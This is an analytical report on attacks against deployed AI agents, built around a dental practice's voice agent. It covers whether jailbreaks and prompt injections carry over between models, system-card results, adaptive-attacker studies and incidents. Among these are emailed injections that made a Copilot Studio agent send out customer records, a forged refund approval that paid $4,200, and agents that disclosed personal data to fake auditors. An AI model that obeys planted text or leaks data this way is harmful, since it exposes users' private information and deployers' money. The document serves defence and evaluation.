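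Deployments of the same model still differ in their system prompts. Talokar and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction to Qwen3-Next's system prompt lowered its scores on harmful tasks by an average of 37 per cent across seven languages. Its scores on harmless tasks fell by about 6 per cent.

An agent's tools and limits then determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Suppose that both agents will believe a caller who claims to be somebody else. The dentist's agent can open a patient's record, so the caller may learn private medical details. If the vet's agent can only list free appointments, the caller learns nothing private. A story that ties up the dentist's line all evening would tie up the vet's for only ten minutes if the vet's program ends every call after that long.

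Sharing a model also makes failures more likely to happen together. If 100 dental practices each had a 1 per cent chance that a new attack would work on their agent, and those chances were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one practice was vulnerable, but probably only one or two would be. If all 100 used an identical agent, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all of them were vulnerable and a 99 per cent chance that none was. The average number of vulnerable practices is one in both cases, but only the identical agents could leave a whole city's patients unable to book on the same evening. Real deployments fall somewhere between these two cases.

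### How far each claim holds

An attack reused word for word sometimes works on another system, most likely when the new target is weaker than the original or runs a closely related model. Against the best current models, wording copied from an old contest is unlikely to work. A deployer can use published attacks to check quickly for obvious weaknesses, but passing that check is little evidence that the system would resist an attacker who writes new ones.

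There is better evidence that tactics carry over between systems. Splitting a task into harmless-looking stages raised the scores of all five models in the STING tests, although the gain for one of them could be chance. Praise prolonged the work of all eight agents in the LoopTrap tests. But the effects varied greatly in size, and changing the language made attacks more effective against some models and less effective against others. A deployer who hears that a tactic has worked on another company's agent should test it on their own agent, with an attacker who is free to adapt.

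The evidence that these systems share a weakness is suggestive but incomplete. Every model in the 2025 contest broke its rules at least once for every kind of target behaviour. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attack in 24 of 37 scenarios. The strongest attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tested still beat Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of their seven targets, in 34 of 100 tasks when they had up to 320 tries at each. None of these models was immune, but they could have failed for different reasons. The JustAsk results on 41 models don't settle the matter either, because an attack could count as successful if the model just described itself.

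Some evidence suggests that attacks work across models for a common reason. In the follow-up contest, text that imitated a model's own reasoning was among the most effective tactics against GPT, Claude and open models, as Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would predict. But it succeeded in only 4.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.2 per cent for attempts of all kinds. No model in the contests had an enforced separation between instructions and data, so the results can't show whether that design would remove the weakness.

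## Do fixes last?

Suppose the dental practice's supplier hears a recording of a caller posing as an auditor and getting the agent to reveal the discount rule. The supplier can block that story with a filter, or wait for the provider to train a model that is harder to fool. The practice can also print the discount on its price list, so that it is no longer a secret.

How long a fix lasts depends partly on what it leaves the attacker to try next.

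| Fix | Who can make it | Who benefits | What the attacker can try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the wording | The deployer, or the platform it used to build the agent | One deployer, or every customer of the platform | The same request in other words |
| Retrain the model | The provider | Every deployer that moves to the new version | A tactic the training didn't cover |
| Change the product so that success gains nothing | The deployer, or the platform by changing a default setting | One product, or every customer that keeps the default | A different target |

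Retraining can reach the most deployers, but not those that stay on an older model, perhaps because they have already tested that model on their own calls. A company that needs to act quickly can also restrict the agent or switch it off.

### What companies did after public failures

In February 2023, a day after Microsoft launched a test version of its search assistant Bing Chat, a student named Kevin Liu got it to recite its hidden instructions, including its codename, Sydney. His original prompt stopped working within days, but he found another way to get the text. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine and kept the product running.

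Later that month, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because long ones had produced bizarre replies, a separate problem from the leak. The company soon began to relax the limit.

Two smaller deployers switched their systems off. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a car for a dollar, and the chatbot soon disappeared from the site. The dealer had bought the chatbot from a supplier that used OpenAI's technology, so neither company could have retrained the model. In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD got its support chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising the company. DPD blamed a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat.

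Switching a chatbot off stops every attack on it, but customers lose the service. These shutdowns also provide no evidence about whether a narrower fix would have lasted, because nobody could keep attacking the same system.

New York City kept its chatbot running after it gave people advice that conflicted with the city's own rules. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, report that the city added a disclaimer and began calling the launch a testing period. The users had asked ordinary questions. A disclaimer may make such users more careful, but it doesn't stop someone who is trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

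Stanley and Lettie reviewed 52 incidents and sorted possible fixes by the stage of the conversation at which they apply. One suggested fix is to answer high-stakes questions with text that a person has approved in advance and let the model answer the rest. A car dealer could do this for prices so that the chatbot no longer writes its own offers, though visitors might still get it to say silly things about cars.

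### Microsoft's Copilot Studio fix

A case from 2025 has a clearer record of what happened after the fix. Microsoft had showcased a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents without writing code. The security company Zenity made a replica of the agent to attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the researchers sent the replica emails containing planted instructions. The first attack made it disclose the names of its data sources and tools. The researchers then used those names to make it email them a whole customer file and dozens of records from a connected Salesforce database. Nobody had to approve the replies or click on anything.

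Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward on 28 April. When Zenity retested the agent the day after the fix, the original injections no longer worked.

Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed. Zenity inferred from its tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised the malicious text, and warned that other wordings would get through. That is plausible, but the article gives no example of a reworded email that got past the fix. Zenity also sells protection for Copilot Studio agents, so it has a commercial reason to call Microsoft's inadequate. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) agrees that the problem remained. Its writer is usually suspicious of such reports, but he took this one seriously because Microsoft had.

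Researchers later succeeded with other attacks on the same platform. In December 2025, the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and got it to change a price from $1,000 to $0. The agent also exposed other customers' records, including card details, according to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*. All the data was fake. Tenable's agent had permission to edit prices and the attack didn't arrive by email, so it didn't directly test Microsoft's April fix.

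Another attack, ShareLeak, was closer to the original. An attacker could type instructions into the comment box of an online form, and an agent that processed the form would look up customer data and send it to the attacker. Someone could use the dentist's "reason for visit" box in the same way. The security company Capsule reported ShareLeak in November 2025, seven months after the first fix, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to Claw Times. Microsoft's official record is *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The April fix stopped the emails that Zenity had reported, but planted text could still make agents on the platform leak data.

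Salesforce responded differently to a similar report about its own agents. It fixed the specific scenario and also changed a default setting so that a person has to confirm actions an agent takes by email. A new wording might still fool the agent, but the attacker would also have to get past that person. The change should last longer than a filter, unless customers turn it off because they tire of confirming routine emails.

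Other companies did less. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary that Zenity's researchers published in August 2025, lists the status of their attacks on several products. OpenAI had blocked an injection that let an attacker search a ChatGPT user's Google Drive. Cursor closed a report about its programming agent as a known issue and advised users to connect only to trusted sources. Salesforce closed a report about its sales assistant while its engineers were still working on a fix. Attacks that the researchers demonstrated in 2024 on Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, still worked a year later.

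*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury calling this kind of hijacking "not a vulnerability you can fix". The cases support his claim for filters, but they provide less evidence about retraining because the researchers didn't compare an old model with a new one.

### How newer models do on the same tests

System cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models, make that comparison. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model in pairs given the same test. All the attacks used text planted in material the agent read.

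| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collection, up to 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5: 6.5 | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0 |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21 |
| Operating a computer, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8 | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43 |
| Programming, attacker adapts | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09 | Claude Fable 5: 0.41 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and the second from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others come from summaries of earlier Anthropic cards, *Section 8* and an article by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

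These are large improvements over a few months. Gray Swan's test is particularly useful because an outside company runs it, using 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The test covers 37 scenarios, and Gray Swan chose attacks that had carried over well from one model to another. Fable 5.1 did much better than models from other companies. The best of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

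A good result on the same test can also go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8 per cent of the time against Fable 5. In Anthropic's September results, those rates were 4.8 and 6.5 per cent. Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 newer attacks to the results it reports.

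Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that an older model answered any request that a safety filter blocked. This probably wasn't the main reason for the increase, because in the tests of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. More likely, the new attacks and scenarios were harder to resist, in which case both models had been less safe than the July figures suggested.

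Comparisons with an earlier model can also exaggerate progress if attackers wrote the test to beat that model. OpenAI acknowledges that older models score badly on its jailbreak tests partly because the prompts were designed to break them. For a similar reason, Anthropic now leaves models out of its Gray Swan results if contestants had targeted them. To check that GPT-6 Astra hadn't merely learned to resist the attacker used in its training, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

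Progress has been uneven as well. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best Gray Swan result so far. On programming and computer-use tests, however, it did better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos Preview, a model from two months earlier. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, counts this as a step backwards and argues that Anthropic disclosed the decline but put it beneath a reassuring headline. A deployer who upgraded from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could therefore have lost some protection.

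A model can also get better at resisting planted text while becoming less likely to refuse its own user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. But it refused less often than any other model in the comparison when users themselves made malicious requests in programming and computer-use tests. For the dentist, the attacker is the user, so a good score on planted text isn't enough.

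In a more relevant OpenAI test, the user tries to override instructions from the deployer or OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of these attempts. OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. These are the best results so far for the dentist's situation, and they support the product view that training can make direct attacks much harder. The tests don't cover a caller who gives no orders but keeps changing his mind about a Tuesday appointment.

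Less evidence is available for Google's newest models. The security company PromptArmor describes its test, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model resisted every earlier benchmark but failed a new one. PromptArmor has an interest in promoting its own test.

### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops a fixed collection of attacks may still fail against new ones. The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the reported success rate for attackers had been near zero. With the new attacks, it was above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

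The defences were of several types. Some changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others retrained the model or added a filter to detect injections. The researchers attacked them with four general methods:

- If they had access to the model's internals, they could calculate which changes to a text would make it more effective.
- They could train a second model to write attacks, rewarding it when one worked.
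- A program could generate many variations, keep the most promising and alter those again.
- People could read the replies and think of something else to try.

Some of the results overstate what a caller could do, because he can't use the first method on a rented model. The last method requires only patience, and people using it beat every defence they faced in a contest with more than 500 participants.

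The original tests of these defences had mostly used attacks that weren't designed to get around them, so the results couldn't show how well the defences would work once attackers learned about them and adapted.

Some fixes may still be useful despite the high success rates. Many of the defences were added to models that are now old, and providers have since trained newer models against attackers that adapt. The study also counted only whether an attack succeeded, so a defence that made attackers work ten times as hard could still appear as a failure. That much protection might be enough for a dental practice with a secret of modest value.

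The 2026 results from Kurakin and colleagues fit both sides of this argument. Recent Gemini models resisted almost all the old contest wordings, but attackers that could adapt still found new ones that worked.

Another follow-up, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), compares successive models more directly. It ran four families of automated jailbreak on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The same panel of five models judged every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. Keeping the panel fixed guards against the common problem of mistaking a change of judge for a change in the model. But the attacks sought harmful content, so the study is weak evidence about discount rules and stalled calls.

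### Why a low success rate may not be low enough

A caller can try again after each failure. If every call has the same probability *p* of success, and no call affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each call has a 2 per cent chance of success, a caller who makes 100 calls has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. He would have an even chance after 35 calls, which would take less than two hours at three minutes each. If retraining reduced the success rate to 0.1 per cent, he would need 693 calls, or about 35 hours on the phone, for the same chance. The agent would still be vulnerable, but few people would spend that long trying to get a discount on dental care.

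The formula matters most when one success is enough to do the harm. Once a caller has heard the discount rule, he can post it online, and later refusals won't make it secret again. The harm from stalling, by contrast, grows with the number of successes. If 2 per cent of a prankster's calls tie up the line, 100 calls will cause about two stalls, and the practice may hardly notice.

Real attempts are rarely independent, since some agents may be much easier to fool than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 20 per cent of calls to one agent in ten and never succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is still 2 per cent, but an attacker who makes 100 calls to a single agent chosen at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, because the agent is probably one of the nine that never fail. When success rates vary between agents like this, the formula overestimates the chance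 of breaking an agent chosen at random.

Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far less often than the formula predicts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. Ten independent attempts would have raised this to 86 per cent, but the rate was only 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent, which is still far too high for an agent with access to anything valuable. In a programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

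The formula can also underestimate the danger. A caller who notices that the agent became more talkative when he mentioned an audit will use that on the next call, so his chances improve. If one caller posts a story that works, the next may start with a chance of success well above 2 per cent.

The deployer can also respond between calls. If the practice noticed the attempts and blocked the caller after three, his overall chance of success, at 2 per cent a call, would be about 6 per cent, unless he changed his number. A low success rate therefore protects the deployer more if somebody is watching for failed attempts.

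### Testing live products over time

Most of the evidence so far comes from a single date or from a test of the model before its release. Products then change as the deployer edits the prompt, the platform updates its filters, and the provider replaces the model. Fable 5.1's system card is dated 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor ten weeks later. A practice that upgraded to the new model would need new results.

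Repeated tests would show whether protection survives these changes. Zenity's retest of Microsoft Copilot after a year is a simple example, and it found something that neither a system card nor a closed ticket would have revealed. A fuller programme, with the deployer's permission, could run three sets of attacks every month:

1. The original attack, word for word.
2. A set of rewordings that testers wrote before the company made its fix and never showed to the company.
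3. New attacks by people who know about the fix and have a fixed number of hours to get round it.

If the original attack stops working but the rewordings still succeed, the company has probably blocked only the wording. If both fail but the new attacks succeed, the fix is broader, and the hours people needed to find those attacks indicate how much harder attacking the agent has become. The testers should also record what each successful attack obtained, because some do no harm, such as persuading the agent to read out the discount rule after the practice has printed it on the price list.

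The testers would need about 300 attempts to have a good chance of detecting an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time. They should also make ordinary bookings each month, because an agent that refuses everyone would look perfectly secure.

They would also need to record how each attack worked. According to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news report, a hacker known as Pliny published the full instructions for Claude Code about two hours after Fable 5.2 came out. They were 953,659 characters long, about 30 times as long as the version Anthropic had published. Somebody had leaked Fable 5's instructions five months earlier, so two further releases of the model hadn't stopped the leaks. But Claude Code is software that people install on their own computers, and outsiders had previously recovered its prompts by decompiling it. If Pliny did something similar, the leak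 isn't evidence about the model's training, and retraining the model wouldn't prevent another.

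## Is it enough to limit what an agent can do?

Training can make an agent harder to fool, but a patient caller may still succeed eventually. What he gains then depends on what the agent can do for him. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends using training as a first filter, which reduces how often a model proposes a forbidden action, and leaving the final decision to a program outside the model.

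Such a program can block an agent from opening a record or paying a refund, but it is less clear how it could stop the agent from spending hours on a pointless phone call.

### The same agents with less access

Li and colleagues built Aegis, a framework for attacking voice agents, and used it to test what happens when a deployer restricts access to data. Aegis simulates a bank's call centre, a company's IT support desk and a logistics firm's dispatcher. In each, the agent has to verify the caller's identity before carrying out tasks such as transferring money, resetting a password or rescheduling a delivery.

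The automated caller pursued one of five goals:

- **Authentication bypass:** getting protected information or services without passing the identity check.
- **Privacy leakage:** obtaining personal details or sensitive internal data.
- **Privilege escalation:** getting more than the caller is entitled to, such as a higher credit limit.
- **Data poisoning:** getting the agent to accept false information that affects what it does later.
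- **Resource abuse:** getting the agent to spend time on things unrelated to its job.

It also played one of five characters: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person or someone pretending to work for the company. Each model faced ten calls for each combination of goal and character, or 50 calls per goal. Each call could last up to ten turns. The seven models were two from OpenAI, three from Google and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

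Li and colleagues ran the tests with two kinds of database access. In one, the agent could read customers' records directly and check the caller's details against them. In the other, it could only send queries to an intermediate program and read the results. The table gives the average success rate across the seven models, in per cent. The last column comes from a small trial in which three people replaced the automated caller.

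| Attacker's goal | Agent reads records | Agent can only send queries | Human callers, agent reads records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 13.5 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Privacy leakage | 19.1 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Privilege escalation | 14.5 | 8.5 | 14.9 |
| Data poisoning | 10.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Resource abuse | 56.3 | 57.4 | 54.1 |

When agents could only send queries, authentication bypass and privacy leakage fell to zero with every model. Resource abuse still succeeded in 45 to 71 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

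The zero success rates probably follow from the design. If a program compares the caller's answer with the one on file, the model doesn't have the right answer to reveal, and a convincing story can't get it to unlock an account. This is a strong reason to put the check in code, but it doesn't show that the models became harder to fool. Even 50 failures in 50 attempts on a model are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

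Li and colleagues conclude that access restrictions alone can't address behavioural attacks, which they say include privilege escalation. But according to its description, the bank's function for raising credit limits may approve requests automatically in a testing mode. A real bank could put a ceiling in that function, and no caller could then talk the agent past it. Some of the remaining escalation may therefore have been possible only because the function lacked a ceiling.

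Resource abuse is harder to prevent by limiting what an agent can do, because the agent does the harm by talking. But the success rate doesn't measure how much time the caller wasted, since the judge could count a call as a success if the agent told one joke or solved one sum. A bank's agent that names the capital of France before returning to the account loses only a few seconds. The agents' prompts also emphasized helpfulness and contained no rule against unrelated questions, so better prompts might have prevented some of these failures.

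With all seven models, the human callers got past the identity check more often than the automated caller did, perhaps because people are better at improvising around security questions. Their results for the other goals were mixed. They faced only agents that could read the records, so the trial doesn't show whether a person could beat the stricter design.

The caller's character made little difference. The broad pattern also stayed the same when the attacker could switch characters during a call, and when Grok-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the attacker.

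All seven models are now old, and GPT-4o served as the attacker, the judge and one of the targets. The published rates don't match whole numbers of successes in 50 calls (10.4 per cent of 50 is 5.2), so they were apparently averaged further. Li and colleagues write that authentication bypass peaked at 20.8 per cent, but the highest figure in their table is 18.0. These problems make small differences between models unreliable, but they don't undermine the contrast between rates of zero and roughly half.

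### What stricter limits cost

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested limits on newer models in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. In the system they tested, a program sits between the agent and a company's records. It checks each request, blocks forbidden changes, and removes protected information from the results before the model reads them. The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of this system in production.

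The study tested text agents on 71 tasks involving simulated support tickets and project records. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and outside limits |
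|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Protected value in the answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden change made | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Requested task completed | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Allowed work completed without a leak | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

The rules in the prompt made the agents less likely to disclose protected data, but the models had usually already read it. Limits imposed outside the prompt prevented nearly all failures. In a separate set of conversations with an attacker that adapted to each reply, these limits reduced the failure rate from 74.9 to 0.9 per cent.

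The agents also completed fewer tasks, with the success rate falling by 18 percentage points overall. This partly reflects the choice of tasks, since the policy was supposed to block or delay 12 of the 71. Agents with outside limits succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the five tasks that needed no restriction, and 72 per cent of the time on the 54 where the program had to narrow the request or the results. The overall fall is therefore a poor estimate of the inconvenience to ordinary customers.

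Hiding a value didn't always keep it secret. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, an agent searched on a hidden field and reported how many records matched each guess. A dentist's agent that can search appointments by name could leak information in the same way, because the number of results might reveal who is a patient.

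Limits can also make an agent more useful. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, wrote an airline's rules as code that checked each action before the agent took it. If an agent tried to cancel a booking against the rules, the code blocked the action and gave the reason. Average success on the airline's customer-service tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent across three recent models, although it fell slightly with one. The tests involved no attackers.

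Task completion fell much more in their tests on planted instructions, which used the older GPT-4o. An agent with a basic defence in its prompt completed 83.7 per cent of harmless tasks. Adding rules about where each instruction and piece of data had come from reduced this to 62.5 per cent. A stricter policy, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text, reduced it to 33.2 per cent. Attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time under either policy, compared with 14.1 per cent under the basic defence.

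The stricter policy would make little sense on a phone line. Everything the caller says is untrusted, so the dentist's agent could not book an appointment once the caller had spoken.

### How OpenAI limits what a deceived agent can send

OpenAI analyses attacks on its agents as a source connected to a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the agent, such as a web page the agent reads. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to someone else. Breaking the connection between them can prevent harm even when the agent is deceived.

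Opening a link can be a sink because a web address can carry data. A deceived agent might add a user's private details to an address, and the site's owner could then read them in the site's logs. A list of trusted sites offers only partial protection, since some of them forward visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check, which the company calls Safe Url:

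1. A separate program with no access to users' conversations collects addresses that are already public.
2. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the collection.
3. If it is there, the agent can open it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data.
4. If it isn't, the system tells the agent to try something else or asks the user to approve the address.

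The apps that ChatGPT builds for users run in a restricted environment that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent. OpenAI reports that its models refuse most of the known attempts to send private data out, so these checks are a backup for the rest. It gives no success rate for the checks in either post. It also warns that a safe address can lead to a page with misleading content, and that too many warnings teach people to approve requests without thinking.

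These safeguards protect a user from a third party, but the dentist's caller is both the user and the attacker. Asking him to approve the disclosure of a patient's record would achieve nothing, so the practice would have to ask the patient, using a phone number it already had. The agent would also disclose the record through its ordinary speech, which the practice can't block without ending the conversation. The practice therefore has to keep anything the caller mustn't hear away from the model, at least until the caller has proved who he is.

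### A budget that retries can't renew

A limit on repetition has to cover every route by which an agent can start again. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a defence that combines several such limits:

1. A trusted program divides a task into fixed stages. It starts the next stage only after confirming in the company's own records that the last one is complete. A statement by the agent that it has finished doesn't count.
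2. Each stage gets one budget of tokens, covering both what the model reads and what it writes. Retrying, restarting or making a new plan doesn't renew it.
3. Before each model call, the program sets aside the most tokens that the call could use. Afterwards, it deducts the actual amount and returns the rest.
4. If the agent runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can try to recover using a shared reserve of 10 per cent of the total. It gets at most three attempts per task, and nothing refills the reserve.

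The budget for a stage is:

*B* = 1.02 × max(*D*, *Q*)

Here *D* is a high estimate of what a stage needs, based on runs without an attacker, and *Q* is the most that the first model call could use. For example, if *D* is 9,000 tokens and *Q* is 6,000, the agent gets 9,180. An attacker can still waste tokens but can't get a new budget by making the agent start again.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service. They compared it with an agent that worked through the same stages without these budgets. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack. When it was not under attack, the agent without budgets used an average of 179,400 tokens.

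| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Reduction with budgets | Change in tasks completed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 |
| Extra text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 |

The budgets saved the most when the attack increased consumption the most. The false errors added only about 22 per cent to normal consumption, so the budgets could prevent little waste. With the extra text, the budgets reduced consumption, but the agent with them completed only 43 per cent of tasks, compared with 57 per cent for the agent without them.

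Across all strengths of each attack, the agent completed an average of 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with the reserve and only 21 to 31 per cent without it. A deployer who sets a hard budget with no way to recover could therefore help an attacker stop legitimate work.

When there was no attack, the defence made little overall difference. Qwen completed 76 per cent of tasks with or without it, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's completion rate rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Total token use changed by less than 2 per cent. The effect varied more between types of task. Qwen's success on retail tasks, for example, fell from 69 to 64 per cent, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 39.

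All the attacks arrived through tools, so these results don't show how well the defence would handle a hostile caller. The dentist's caller would use up his budget by talking, but so would a patient who needed everything repeated. Checking for completed stages also helps less on the phone, because a worried patient may talk for eight minutes before there is an appointment to record. The experiment's overall time limit was 35 minutes per task, long enough for one caller to do real harm to a practice with two phone lines.

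### When a limit relies on the attacker's word

A rule that refunds need approval doesn't help if an attacker can fake the approval. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes some of the techniques De Ceukelaire used to earn more than $50,000 in rewards. In one example, a customer's message included an invented earlier exchange in which the company had approved a refund. The support software displayed the invented text as a genuine message from staff, and the agent paid out $4,200.

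The agent mistakenly inferred authority from text that the customer could write. If the program had looked for a staff member's approval in its own records, the forged exchange would have made no difference. In a simple test of this principle in *KedgeFlow* (2026), a forged approval in a tool's response gained no authority because a separate policy made the decision. But in another test, an overly permissive policy authorised a harmful action. The tests used fixed inputs and no language model, so they checked the design, not how often a model would be fooled.

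A newer model can also accept a user's invented role. In an example from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a telecoms agent running on GPT-5.2 disclosed a customer's email address, phone number and postal address to someone claiming to be an internal billing specialist conducting an audit. This single case doesn't show how often the trick works, but it does show that the tool returned the customer's details without separate proof of the user's role.

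Identity checks can also fail because a company's channels don't share information. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a chat agent that asked for a code sent by email and limited the number of guesses. Someone who reached that limit could call the company's phone line, which might keep a separate count or use a weaker check. Some phone systems trust the number a call appears to come from, which a caller can fake. Others ask for a few digits that an attacker can guess if allowed enough attempts.

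With email, different programs can also interpret the same message differently. A mail system may verify the attacker's own address while the agent looks up the account of another person named in the message. Even if both programs work as intended, nothing ensures that the address and the account belong to the same person.

A human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that a reviewer and an agent can receive different versions of the same message, so the reviewer may approve a request that looks harmless. The reviewer needs to see both the customer's message and the action the agent is about to take, including details such as the amount and recipient of a refund.

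Intigriti runs programmes that reward people for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them. The report doesn't give the number of companies tested or how many resisted, but the rewards suggest some companies considered the problems serious.

An outside check can also have an ordinary bug. Willison attributed the Instagram account thefts to the power that Meta had given its support bot. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) reports that the AI support tool worked as intended, but that separate code failed to check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, so the system sent a password reset link to the wrong person.

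The flaw was open to abuse for more than six weeks. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that some criminals shared videos and instructions showing how the attack worked.

If Meta's explanation is right, making the model harder to fool would not have fixed the missing check. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it even after an attacker had reset the password. This is a good reason not to rely on a single check outside the model.

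### The dentist's agent, redesigned

The evidence for outside limits is strongest where an agent can do harm only through a program, such as by opening a record or paying a refund. The dental practice can use such limits to protect its patients' data, but protecting its phone lines will require more compromise.

Anyone may ask for the opening hours or book a first appointment without proving their identity. Before the agent discusses or changes an existing appointment, the program sends a code to the phone number in the patient's file. The program checks the code itself and restricts the rest of the call to that patient's record, so the model can't access another one. The agent gives the same reply whether or not the caller's details match a patient, because a different reply would reveal who is registered.

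The program counts wrong codes for each patient across phone, chat and email. After three, it stops automated access and alerts the staff. A caller could give wrong codes on purpose to lock a patient out, so the patient must still be able to reach a person.

When the agent looks up a verified patient, it receives the date and time of her next appointment but not her full record. The list of free appointments contains only times. The agent doesn't read the "reason for visit" box on the booking form, which staff read, so nobody can use the box to plant instructions for a later call.

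The program caps the length of each reply, the number of model and tool calls, and the total tokens used in a phone call, including any restarts. After three identical requests for confirmation, it offers to transfer the caller to a person. A ten-minute limit applies only when both lines are busy, so patients who need longer aren't cut off unnecessarily.

The practice also sets a daily spending limit. When the agent reaches it, calls should go to staff or voicemail. If the agent switched off with no fallback, an attacker could close the phone line by running up the bill.

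The practice publishes the 15 per cent discount or stops offering it, so the prompt no longer contains anything that would cause harm if the agent read it aloud.

During opening hours, the agent can pass a call to the receptionist. In the evening, it offers a callback and gives an emergency number. The receptionist's screen shows whether the program verified the caller and how many codes failed. This information appears separately from the agent's summary of the call because a dishonest caller could influence the summary.

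| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checked by code | A caller talking his way into a patient's record | Someone who has the patient's phone or tricks her into revealing the code | Patients who have changed their number must wait for staff |
| Narrow lookups | Disclosure of details the agent never receives | Disclosure of the details it does receive, and guesses based on them | The agent can't answer questions about past treatment |
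| Call and spending limits | Endless loops and unlimited bills | Time-wasting below the limits, and repeat calls | Some slow callers must finish with a person |
| No secrets in the prompt | Harm from a leaked prompt | The leak itself, and false statements by the agent | The practice gives up its private discount |
| A route to a person | Honest callers getting stuck with the agent | Callers who deceive or delay the staff | Staff time, and a wait outside opening hours |

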